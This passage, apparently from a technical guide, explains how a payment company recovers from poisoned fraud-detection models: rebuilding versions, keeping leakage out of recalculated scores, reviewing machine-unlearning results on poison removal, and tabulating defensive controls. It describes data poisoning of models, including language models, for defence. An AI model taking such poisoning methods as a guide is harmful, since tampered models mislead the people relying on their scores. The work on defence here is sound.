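Some steps can run at the same time, so the total time is that of the longest path, $6 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 17$ hours. The new models would be ready for a staged release at 02:00 on Friday.

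One new device-reputation model is enough for live use, so there is no need to rebuild all 72. Recalculating the past scores in step 3 takes more care, because a model trained on Thursday has learned from later events. Using it for Monday's scores would give the payment-risk model information that was not available at the time. Monday's 08:30 version avoids this if its input is limited to the clean events that came before each payment.

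In step 4, the company should keep the original scores next to the corrected ones because investigators will need to know which scores the live model read. The company can correct labels that came only from its own model's decisions, but it cannot learn the truth about a payment it wrongly blocked.

The plan works only if the company still has the old versions. If it keeps only the last 48 hourly models, the oldest one on Thursday morning dates from Tuesday 09:30, and every saved copy is poisoned. Investigators may also be wrong about when the poisoning began. Before relying on Monday's versions, they should test them on the thieves' phones and compare the results with those of a version from several weeks earlier.

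Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this work by removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. *Potion* (2024) reports that two leading methods failed on an earlier benchmark of poison removal and that a third had limited success. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier, assuming that the owner had already identified the poisoned examples. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. For models that the payment company retrains every hour or day anyway, rebuilding is safer and costs little. Unlearning would be more useful for a large language model, which is very expensive to retrain.

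### Matching controls to failures

No single control covers an attack from its entry point to the last model it affects. The table includes the staged releases, fallbacks and checks on incoming data that Cloudflare adopted after its outage.

| Control | What it prevents, detects or limits | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rights to read, write and publish | Prevents one stolen account from changing both data and live models | More permissions to maintain, slower changes | Attackers who use an account that needs its rights |
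| Registered access to outputs | Prevents undeclared consumers | Approval work | Copies that a registered consumer passes on |
| Separate training and live databases | Limits tampering to one side | A second set of credentials and a nightly comparison | False values that the live service logs |
| Signatures on models and data | Detect altered or substituted files | Key management, signing every version | Poison that was there before signing |
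| Checks on incoming data | Prevent the use of missing, malformed or impossible values | False alarms, rejected updates | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Detects harmful upgrades and shifted thresholds | Storage, computing time, protection of customer data | New attacks and people's reactions |
| Fault injection | Detects silent defaults and fragile features | Engineers' time | Faults that nobody thought to try |
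| Comparison of scores on each dependency | Detects recalibration, stale data and pipeline faults | Frequent false alarms | Changes to a few values, or very slow ones |
| Staged release | Limits how many customers a bad version reaches | Slower updates | Harm that takes weeks to appear |
| Fallback for missing or rejected data | Limits damage while an input is unavailable | Extra fraud, lost sales or more reviews | Attackers who cause the gap on purpose |
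| Second independent signal | Limits the effect of one bad score | More honest customers stopped, another system to run | Shared encoders or data sources |
| Fault tracing | Limits the time before repair | Logs of every intermediate output | Often blames the wrong component |
| Recovery by lineage | Limits how long poison stays in later models | Stored old versions, hours or days of rebuilding | Unrecorded consumers, a wrong starting time |
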